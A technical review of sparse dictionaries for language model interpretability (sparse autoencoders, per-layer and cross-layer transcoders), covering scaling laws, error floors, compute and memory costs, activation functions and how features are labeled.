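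The features also scored better on two automated interpretability measures, both judged by a language model. Some of this gain may come from the features activating less often. With a total L0 near 88, the average feature is active on one token in 3,400 at a width of 300,000, and on one in 114,000 at 10 million. McDougall and colleagues found that rarely active features get slightly higher interpretability scores in their SAEs.

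Explanations that are too broad can also get high automated scores. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because it mostly measured how well the explanation covered the feature's activations and hardly penalized false positives. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in wider dictionaries, where features are more specific.

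Ameisen and colleagues built unpruned attribution graphs for 260 prompts. The average replacement and completeness scores both rose as dictionaries got wider, with "large but diminishing returns". Wider dictionaries therefore shift influence from error nodes to features. They also saw individual features become less general with width, and the largest dictionaries responded to perturbations slightly less faithfully.

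Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, up to about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer model and 16 billion for Haiku, so longer training may account for part of the improvement. In Haiku they also raised the sparsity penalty with width, because L0 would otherwise have grown. A stronger penalty normally makes reconstruction worse, so it can't explain the lower error, but it does explain why L0 fell. The two series show the effect of a larger training budget, most of which went into width.

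### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's open suite for the Gemma 3 models lets outside researchers make their own comparisons. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at two widths for every layer, and at a finer range of widths for four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through.

| Dictionary | Layers | Widths, per layer | Target L0, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | All | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 |
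| Transcoders | Four per model | 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Residual-stream SAEs | Four per model | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |

The two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, also have CLTs at two widths, one twice the other.

McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, using FVU and the increase in the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted. To score interpretability, they showed a language model some passages that activated a feature and some that did not, and asked it to explain the feature. They then asked it to use the explanation to identify which passages in a mixed list activated the feature.

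For residual-stream SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but width had no significant effect on interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues found that interpretability improved with width, but the two studies used different kinds of dictionary and different scoring methods. The Gemma training also penalized features that were active very often, and it used a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. Both choices could make narrow and wide dictionaries more alike. Wider dictionaries did not produce less interpretable features in either study, at least by automated scores.

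Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 256,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 per layer for finding features linked to a behavior, for example to steer the model. For attribution graphs, it recommends the transcoders trained on all layers. Wider transcoders allow a "richer analysis", but on the larger models they can require so much computation that 16,000 features per layer may be the practical choice. This advice is based on experience. The technical paper compares attribution graphs across dictionary types but not across widths.

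### A controlled test on Qwen3-8B

Zhuo and colleagues separated width from sparsity by fixing the number of active features in their CLTs for Qwen3-8B at an average of 10 per layer. They trained separate CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, all on 3.2 billion tokens and with the same optimization settings. With $m$ for the width per layer, the unexplained variance followed a power law:

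$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

In a second series they kept the width at 32,768 per layer and varied $k$, the average number of active features per layer, from 5 to 20. This gave

$$\text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Since $2^{-0.16}$ is about 0.89, doubling the width cuts the error by about 11%. Doubling the number of active features cuts it by about 9%. These are small returns for twice as many features. To halve the error by width alone, the dictionary has to grow by a factor of

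$$2^{1/0.16} \approx 76$$

The widest CLT left 27.1% of the variance unexplained. If the law continued to hold, halving that to 13.5% would take about 2.5 million features per layer, or 90 million in total, three times as many as in the largest Haiku CLT. Halving it by activating more features instead would be even less practical. It would take about 207 times as many active features, or roughly 2,070 per layer, which would no longer be sparse in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

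The extrapolation to 76 times the width is uncertain because the fit covers only a factor of four, a range over which a pure power law is almost indistinguishable from one that levels off. The fit implies an FVU of about 33.8% at 8,192 features per layer. Suppose that 15% of the variance could not be explained at any width, and that the rest of the error followed a steeper power law through the same two endpoints. At the middle width, 16,384, this curve would differ from the pure power law by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it would never fall to 13.5%.

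The fixed training budget may instead make the estimated exponent too small. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.65 power of its width for GPT-4, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about 2.5 times as many tokens. Zhuo and colleagues chose 3.2 billion tokens because the reconstruction loss had plateaued by then, but if the widest CLT was still improving slightly, the true exponent is a little larger than 0.16.

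Zhuo and colleagues computed replacement and completeness scores only at 32,768 features per layer, so the evidence that graph scores improve with width still comes from the Anthropic series, where wider dictionaries were also trained for longer.

### The error floor in SAE scaling laws

Earlier work on SAEs covered a wider range and did find signs of a floor. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on one GPT-4 layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. With $n$ for the width at that layer and $k$ for the number of active features, they fitted the normalized error, which is the same quantity as FVU, with

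$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second depends only on $k$, so no number of additional features reduces it. For $k = 50$ the formula simplifies to

$$L(n) \approx 1.68\,n^{-0.181} + 0.192$$

The width exponent depends on $k$. It is 0.11 when 10 features are active and 0.18 when 50 are, so extra width helps more if the dictionary may use more features at a time. The formula gives these values for $k = 50$:

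| Width at one layer | Part that width can reduce | Floor | Total error | Reduction in total from doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.446 | 6.7% |
| 1.05 million | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.327 | 4.9% |
| 16.8 million | 0.082 | 0.192 | 0.274 | 3.5% |

At the largest width, the floor makes up 70% of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggested that activations may contain another kind of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

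They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same L0, and that the error in these models falls more slowly as SAE width increases. This fits Anthropic's results, where 30 million features left a larger error in Haiku than 10 million did in the small research model.

Gao and colleagues warn that the errors of dictionaries of different widths are not strictly comparable. A wider dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active features, because each active feature is chosen from a longer list. Each doubling of the width adds about one bit per active feature, so the error should fall somewhat even if the new features don't correspond to anything in particular.

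For this reason they also tested the features themselves. On GPT-2 small, they took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting the sentiment or language of a text, and searched each SAE for the single feature that best predicted the answer. Wider SAEs generally did better. Simple word patterns also matched the features of wider SAEs more accurately when few features were active at a time. Both results suggest that extra width adds some recognizable features, although a search is more likely to find a good predictor when there are more features to choose from.

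### Rare concepts

The simplest explanation for diminishing returns is that a dictionary learns common concepts first, so each additional feature represents a rarer one. Templeton and colleagues saw this pattern in the SAEs they trained for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites the Templeton study for power-law scaling and for the finding that SAEs learn concepts approximately in order of frequency.

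Michaud and colleagues turn this into a small model. Let the $i$-th most common concept be present with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Suppose also that each concept is simply present or absent, and that one feature is enough to represent it. The best dictionary with $N$ features then covers the $N$ most common concepts, and its remaining error comes from all the others:

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

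The error therefore falls as a power law, even though every feature is useful and represents exactly one concept. If this alone caused the exponent that Zhuo and colleagues measured, $\alpha$ would be 0.16, and a concept's frequency would fall slightly faster than in inverse proportion to its rank. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern.

To represent a rare concept, a dictionary needs training examples of it as well as a feature for it. If total L0 stayed near its final value of 235, the average feature of the largest Haiku CLT was active on about 125,000 of the 16 billion training tokens. The rarest features would have had far fewer examples. Gao and colleagues note that if the token budget keeps growing more slowly than the width, training per feature eventually approaches zero.

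Under this explanation, a wider dictionary trained on enough data could learn the missing concepts. The explanation predicts no floor, so it cannot fully account for the results from the GPT-4 SAEs.

### Error that persists at any width

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the variance that an SAE fails to explain, which they call "dark matter". Using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they divided it into three parts: error from absent features, which a wider SAE would learn; linear error, which a linear function of the original activation can predict; and nonlinear error, which is the remainder.

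Only the first part of the error is sure to shrink as the dictionary grows. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that nonlinear error stays roughly constant over a tenfold range of widths in the middle layers of Gemma 2. Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best feature activations helped only very slightly, so a poor choice of activations is not the main cause. Adding a linear transformation of the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more. This suggests that some of the information missing at one layer is easier to capture at another, which is also one reason for using cross-layer dictionaries.

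Zaher and colleagues attribute the persistent error to the shape of the activations. A sum of a few decoder directions always lies in a flat subspace. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a flat approximation can be exact at one point, but its error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point.

To separate the effect of curvature from that of dimension, one experiment trained separate TopK SAEs on each of 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs had 256 to 4,096 features, with 32 active at a time. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the reconstruction error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat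 surfaces almost without error.

Zaher and colleagues then examined 844 existing SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The width exponent was high near the input and low in the middle layers, and it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the corresponding depth. Layers with more strongly curved activations had lower exponents, and curvature predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than depth did. A scaling law from a single layer is therefore a poor guide to a whole model, and averages over layers, like those for the CLTs, can hide layers where extra width does little.

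The evidence for a floor in Gemma 2 is weaker. Most layers have SAEs at only two widths, which is too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. At the six layers with more widths, the fitted floors were higher where curvature and dimension were higher. In this suite, as in the Anthropic series, the training budget also varied with width.

### Features spent on curved structures

Curved structures could also slow progress by using up features. A model may represent a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, as points on a circle. Four features pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. If the dictionary can use only one feature per point, it does better with many directions spaced evenly around the circle. The average squared error is then 18% of the squared radius with four features, 5% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen.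 The added features divide the circle into shorter arcs but don't represent new concepts.

Michaud and colleagues call this tiling and observed it when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until the SAEs used dozens of features. With points from higher-dimensional hollow spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 features.

Tiling matters for wide dictionaries because it competes with the discovery of rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues extend their model by letting the loss on each structure fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when $n_i$ features tile it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, tiling soon stops paying off, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the best dictionary puts most of its features on common structures, and the number of concepts it finds, $D$, lags behind:

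$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts. The effect can be large even if only one structure permits tiling. In a numerical simulation where only the most common concept could be tiled, the optimal dictionary of 100 million features covered about 3 million concepts and used nearly all its remaining features to tile the most common one.

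The simulation computes the best allocation of features under the model's assumptions, without training an SAE. One assumption is that different concepts occupy orthogonal subspaces, which is untrue of real models if they rely on superposition. No one knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste features in this way.

Michaud and colleagues' own experiments give some reason to doubt that SAEs tile structures with many features. When the points varied in distance from the center, as they would if a concept can be present more or less strongly, tiling stopped early. The SAEs learned about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, and gained nothing from more. Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If many features tiled one small structure, their decoder directions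 should be nearly parallel, but in some of these SAEs only 10 to 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, which had about 262,000 features, all of those neighbors were dead. Many of the live features in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a structure there during training and then stopped.

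## Comparing dictionary designs at equal width and equal cost

Researchers can reduce the errors in an attribution graph by widening the dictionary or changing its design. The main design choice is between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs). CLTs score better at equal width, but each CLT feature has many decoder directions, so part of the advantage might come from having more parameters.

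### The cost of cross-layer decoders

The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B has 32,768 features in each of 36 layers. Each encoder or decoder direction has 4,096 numbers, so one direction for every feature in a layer takes $32{,}768 \times 4{,}096$, or about 134 million, parameters. The encoders of all 36 layers have 4.8 billion parameters in total.

PLTs of the same width need equally many parameters for their decoders, which makes 9.7 billion in total. In a CLT for a model with $L$ layers, a feature that reads at layer $\ell$ writes to $L - \ell + 1$ layers and has a separate decoder direction for each. The number of decoder matrices in the whole dictionary is therefore

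$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(L-\ell+1) = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

For 36 layers this gives 666 decoder matrices instead of 36, with 89.4 billion parameters. The whole CLT has 94 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the PLTs and more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B. The number of decoder matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model twice as deep would need about four times as many.

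Memory is the first obstacle. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) describes a replication of circuit tracing on open models by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The researchers found that two bytes per parameter are enough for the dictionary itself. But the usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each. At ten bytes per parameter, the Qwen3-8B dictionary takes up about 940 gigabytes before any gradients or activations, which requires twelve 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs. PLTs of the same width take about a tenth as much memory, and researchers can train them one layer at a time, with less than 3 gigabytes per layer.

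Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing time for two open models, assuming that the GPUs run at half their peak speed:

| Model | Features over all layers | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

Training the second CLT takes 18 times as much compute as training the first. The extra features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the larger model, which has 42 layers instead of 26 and a wider residual stream. Researchers train the CLT once per model and can then trace any number of prompts.

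### Storing the activations

Training a CLT or a full set of PLTs requires the input and output of every MLP layer for every training token. In Llama 3.2 1B, these are two vectors of 2,048 numbers in each of 16 layers, or 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. One billion tokens take up more than 130 terabytes, the figure Lindsey and colleagues give. At the same precision, the 3.2 billion tokens for the Qwen3-8B dictionary would take up 1.9 petabytes.

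Zhuo and colleagues avoided this by computing the activations during training. They kept a buffer with the activations of 163,840 tokens, drew each batch from it at random, and refilled it with samples from new text. The buffer mixes tokens from many documents, because neighboring tokens have similar activations. It is unclear how much this mixing matters. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without it, but in the replication, mixing made training more stable and hardly changed the final dictionary.

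Computing activations during training repeats work when a researcher trains several dictionaries on the same text. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that compresses the activations to one byte per number and stores them. Compression reduced the storage for Llama 3.2 1B's activations on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

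### Sparse decoding

In a simple implementation, the decoder multiplies every feature's activation by all of its decoder directions, even when the activation is zero. The Qwen3-8B dictionary has 1.18 million features across all layers and activates 360 of them per token, so almost all of these multiplications have no effect on the result. Sparse decoding looks up the decoder directions of the active features and adds only those.

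Zhuo and colleagues count the operations for one training step. Let $F$ be the number of features per layer, $D$ the dimension of the residual stream and $K$ the number of active features over all layers. For each token, the encoders take $4LFD$ operations. The decoders take

$$6FDL(L+1) \ \text{(dense)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 6KD(L+1) \ \text{(sparse)}$$

Both counts include the backward pass and a second decoding for the loss term that revives dead features. For Qwen3-8B, sparse decoding reduces the decoding operations from 1.07 trillion to 0.33 billion. Encoding still takes 19 billion, so the total falls by a factor of about 56.

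The time per step fell much less, from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds on 128 GPUs, a speedup of 2.9. Most of the gain came from reorganizing the work between GPUs. In the original arrangement, each GPU held some of the features and computed a partial reconstruction of the whole output, and the GPUs then added up these large vectors. Zhuo and colleagues instead gave each GPU a slice of the output dimensions, so the GPUs only had to exchange the active features. This cut the step to 0.552 seconds, with each GPU still multiplying by all the zeros. Skipping the zeros saved another 0.2 seconds.

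Memory bandwidth limits further gains. A dense multiplication can reuse a decoder direction for many tokens after the GPU loads it, but a sparse lookup usually cannot. In tests by Lindsey and colleagues, the fastest sparse programs already ran at about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows. The choice of program still matters, because the slowest one they tried took ten times as long as the fastest.

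At the speeds Zhuo and colleagues measured, training on all 3.2 billion tokens in steps of 8,192 tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111 on 128 GPUs. Sparse decoding also reduces the decoders' share of the operations to less than 2%, so a CLT needs hardly more arithmetic than PLTs of the same width. It still needs almost ten times as much memory for its parameters.

A JumpReLU dictionary has many active features early in training, so sparse decoding is slower than dense decoding at first. CLT-Forge therefore measures L0 during training and switches to sparse decoding when L0 is low enough. Draye and colleagues found that the switch starts saving time earlier in wider dictionaries. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B on about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on eight H100s. By the count above, this CLT has 20 billion parameters, while the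 model has little more than one billion. The CLT left about 25% of the variance unexplained.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the training needed for Gemma Scope 2 by starting its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained, so the features did not have to form from random directions.

### Shorter paths at equal width

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs on their 18-layer model, using up to 10 million features in total for each. At equal width, the CLTs were better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability, and their replacement model matched the original model's output more often. Both designs clearly beat the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero, an alternative that needs no training.

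The attribution graphs also improved. Averaged over the test prompts, CLT graphs had higher replacement and completeness scores, and more of the influence ran over short paths. Switching from PLTs to CLTs raised the scores more than any other change the researchers made. They show these averages only as curves. The exact figures they print describe two example graphs:

| Example prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
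|---|---|---|---|
| An analogy between countries and capitals | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone) | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| The same prompt | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The scores in the last two rows are for pruned graphs, so they are lower than they would be for the full graphs. These figures don't show how large the difference is on a typical prompt.

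Long paths appear in PLT graphs partly because models write the same information at several layers. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks what earlier layers wrote. Later layers have to write the information again more strongly to keep it usable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The CLT graph replaced them with features in layer 1, which can write to all later layers directly.

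Because errors accumulate along a path, the shorter paths could account for most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.37. Suppose that each step preserves a share equal to the completeness score. With the path lengths from the other example, this predicts replacement scores of

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

If the PLT paths were as short as the CLT paths, the second value would rise to 0.56. The match with the actual scores is partly luck, because the lengths and scores come from different prompts.

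Chains of features traced with PLTs are also more likely to break. If the dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature at even one layer, the chain stops there and an error node takes the feature's place. The CLT avoids this by leaving the repeated steps out of the graph. However, the original model may well perform those steps, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that omitting them can misrepresent the mechanism.

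### The comparison at equal cost

A PLT feature has two directions, one for its encoder and one for its decoder. A CLT feature has one encoder direction and on average $(L+1)/2$ decoder directions. The ratio of their parameters is

$$\frac{1 + (L+1)/2}{2} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

| Model | MLP layers | PLT features for the price of one CLT feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4.75 |
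| 18-layer research model (no MLP in its first layer) | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11.25 |

In the 18-layer model, PLTs with 10 million features thus have as many parameters as a CLT with 2 million. Without sparse decoding, training either one on the same number of tokens also takes about the same number of operations.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The researchers conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, but they also expect PLTs to produce interesting results for groups that find them easier to train.

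In the replication on GPT-2, CLTs also had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity, even with equal numbers of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues add that PLTs were worse, but not dramatically. The advantage of CLTs at equal width is therefore partly due to their larger size, and it is smaller at equal cost.

These comparisons cover models with 12 to 17 MLP layers. In deeper models, a CLT feature requires more compute relative to a PLT feature, but PLT paths can also become longer. No one has yet shown which effect is stronger in a model as deep as Qwen3-8B, for which Zhuo and colleagues trained only CLTs.

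### Attempts to get the benefit for less

One option is to keep the PLTs and add a connection between layers that takes little compute, such as the matrix in a skip transcoder that maps input directly to output. An earlier feature's contribution to the residual stream then passes through the matrices of later layers, so the feature affects later MLP outputs much as a CLT feature would, without extra decoders.

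Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs in the replication, but on GPT-2 they did not improve the replacement score and usually made it worse. On Llama 3.2 1B they seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT. This is probably because skip connections pass on errors as well as features. Suppose an MLP layer writes 10 units in some direction, of which a PLT's features supply 8 and the error node 2. After adding a skip connection, the features supply 7, the skip connection 2 and the error node 1. The layer's own error has halved, but if half of what passes through the skip connection comes from error nodes in earlier layers, errors still supply 2 of the 10 units.

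The replication also tested sharing parameters across layers to reduce their number. In an incremental CLT, each feature has one encoder and one decoder per layer, and its activation at a given layer is the sum of what all encoders up to that layer have detected. All encoders up to a layer share that layer's decoder, so training takes no more operations than training PLTs with the same number of features. These dictionaries performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection added, they matched CLTs with the same number of parameters, a result the researchers were still investigating.

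In another variant, each feature used the same decoder direction at every layer. This worked well only with a learned scale and offset for each target layer, and even then it was no better than the incremental version. A CLT feature apparently benefits when it can write different things at different layers.

Some sharing may still be possible. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes a variant of crosscoders, which are dictionaries that reconstruct the activations of several layers together. In this variant, all features build their directions for each layer from a smaller, shared set. Training also hides random layers, which penalizes features that depend on a single layer. On four models with up to about 2 billion parameters, these dictionaries cut reconstruction error by 25% to 50% compared with ordinary crosscoders. Crosscoders reconstruct activations rather than imitate MLP layers, so it is unclear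 whether a CLT would gain as much.

### Training for better graphs

Researchers who want good graphs might train transcoders for good predictions instead of accurate layer outputs. The replication tested this on a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2. After ordinary training, the researchers replaced all of the model's MLP layers with the transcoders, then trained the transcoders further to bring the resulting predictions closer to the original model's, while still penalizing reconstruction errors.

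The predictions moved closer to the original model's, with KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) falling from 0.33 to 0.20. Unexplained variance barely changed, rising from 0.226 to 0.23, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's errors, which would improve the final prediction without routing more influence through features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a higher weight on reconstruction might have prevented the drop. When Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score directly, training was unstable and noisy.

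Among dictionaries of the same design, those with lower reconstruction error usually have higher replacement scores. This pattern does not hold across designs that differ in skip connections or this additional training, so a researcher who wants to trace circuits cannot choose between designs by FVU alone.

You can get a graph with few features by training the dictionary to activate few, or by letting it activate many and pruning the graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two and found that a balance between them worked best. They recommend training with an L0 about five to ten times the number of features per token that should remain after pruning. For a graph with 20 features per token, the dictionary should activate 100 to 200. Pruning can be tailored to what matters for the output on a particular prompt, while the sparsity constraint in training has to work for all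 text at once, which probably explains why relying on that constraint alone gives worse graphs.

### Activation functions

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active features in a CLT for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 features per layer: JumpReLU and three variants of TopK. Per-layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer. Cross-layer TopK, their own proposal, keeps the 360 strongest across all 36 layers, ranked by activation times the combined length of the decoder directions. Cross-layer BatchTopK selects the strongest features across all layers and all tokens in a training batch, so the number can vary between tokens but averages 360 per token.

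| Activation function | L0, over all layers | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts, the same ones for all four dictionaries.

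Cross-layer TopK does better than the per-layer version because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With 10 features active in each layer, the unexplained variance was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. When the number per layer was not fixed, the dictionary activated 12 to 14 features in most of the middle layers and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer, where features from earlier layers can supply much of the output. Reconstruction became slightly worse in the final nine layers and improved in the other 27.

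BatchTopK had the lowest error during training, 26.98%, but it selects features across a batch. To use the dictionary on a single prompt, researchers have to replace this selection with a fixed threshold for each feature. They estimate the threshold from batches in which the feature was active, and for a rare feature these tend to be batches where it was unusually strong. The threshold is then too high and the feature stays off when it should be on, which is why only 289 features were active per token in the test.

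In the JumpReLU dictionary, 41% of features were dead, meaning they had not activated for about 8 million tokens, which left around 19,000 live features per layer. This loss of width can explain only part of the higher error. The scaling law that Zhuo and colleagues fitted for width predicts an FVU of about 29.5% for a dictionary of that size, and the higher L0 should have reduced it further.

Training problems are a likely cause of the rest. The run used a penalty that grows with the distance from a target L0 of 360. The penalty became too weak to counter the reconstruction loss as L0 neared the target, and L0 got stuck at 452. A stronger penalty can reduce L0 too fast and kill features, so finding a good setting takes repeated runs, each using as much compute as the last.

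In the replication, by contrast, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, with ReLU and TopK close behind. Lindsey and colleagues used smaller models and the tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues. They also report that JumpReLU needs careful tuning. The two results are compatible if JumpReLU is good when researchers can tune it carefully and unreliable when they can't. A low number of dead features does not prove that the tuning succeeded, because one common remedy, a loss term that pushes inactive features toward their thresholds, can keep useless features alive, according to the replication.

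JumpReLU also had the second-highest replacement score in the Qwen3-8B comparison, despite its high error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which offer more paths for influence. This makes replacement scores hard to compare between dictionaries with different L0. The two TopK designs have the same L0, so the gain of 0.04 between them must come from better allocation of features.

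### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

A PLT and an SAE of the same width have the same number of parameters, so comparing them at equal width is also fair in terms of compute. The PLT has the harder task, because an SAE for the MLP output receives as input the vector it has to reconstruct, while a PLT has to predict that vector from the MLP input.

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues made the first rigorous comparison of transcoders and SAEs and found that transcoders did at least as well. In 2025, researchers compared SAEs for MLP outputs with transcoders and skip transcoders in several models with up to 2 billion parameters. Skip transcoders gave the best trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability, beating SAEs on either measure when the other was held equal. Transcoders also did better than SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for dictionaries. They showed less feature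 absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some cases of a general one, and their features were more useful for classifying text. The researchers advised others to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and use transcoders or skip transcoders instead.

The case for skip transcoders is weaker for circuit tracing, because the replication found that their lower reconstruction error did not reliably improve the graphs. The advice also applies only to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. An SAE trained on the residual stream represents everything earlier layers have added to it, including what attention heads have copied from other tokens, whereas a transcoder represents only what the MLP layers add.

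## Tests of what single features respond to

To read an attribution graph, researchers need a label for each feature in it, and the graph's scores do not show whether the labels are right.

### How a feature gets its label

Ameisen and colleagues label features mostly by hand. They look at the passages in a large text collection on which a feature is most active, and at others on which it is less active. They also check which output tokens the feature most strongly promotes or suppresses through the residual stream. The easiest features to label are those in early layers that respond to one word and those in late layers that promote one word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labeling them may also require looking at the other features they connect to.

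A feature's strongest activations can be a poor guide to the rest, because weak activations often occur on unrelated text. In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, one feature is active on the name but more strongly on the word "synergy". A label based on the passages that activate it most would miss what it contributes to this prompt.

The text that follows an activation can also suggest the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after it in ordinary text. The feature also directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, which fits this label. But when they looked at its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The first label was at least five times too broad, since 1,000 of these problems have a sum ending in 5 and at most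 200 add numbers with those endings. The dictionary has separate features for other pairs of final digits, such as 7 and 8.

Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can list every case. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they make more mistakes in areas where this isn't possible, such as when they try to tell apart dozens of features related to refusals.

### Explanations written by a language model

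Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers often use a language model to do it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

Automated scores for such explanations are at least repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports running a set of standard tests five times on one SAE with 65,000 features. A difference of 0.04 between two dictionaries' automated interpretability scores was well above the noise, so a single run is enough for most comparisons. Another score varied by 16% to 39% between runs in some settings.

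We may learn little about a dictionary from a score, even a repeatable one. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs but kept the SAEs' directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

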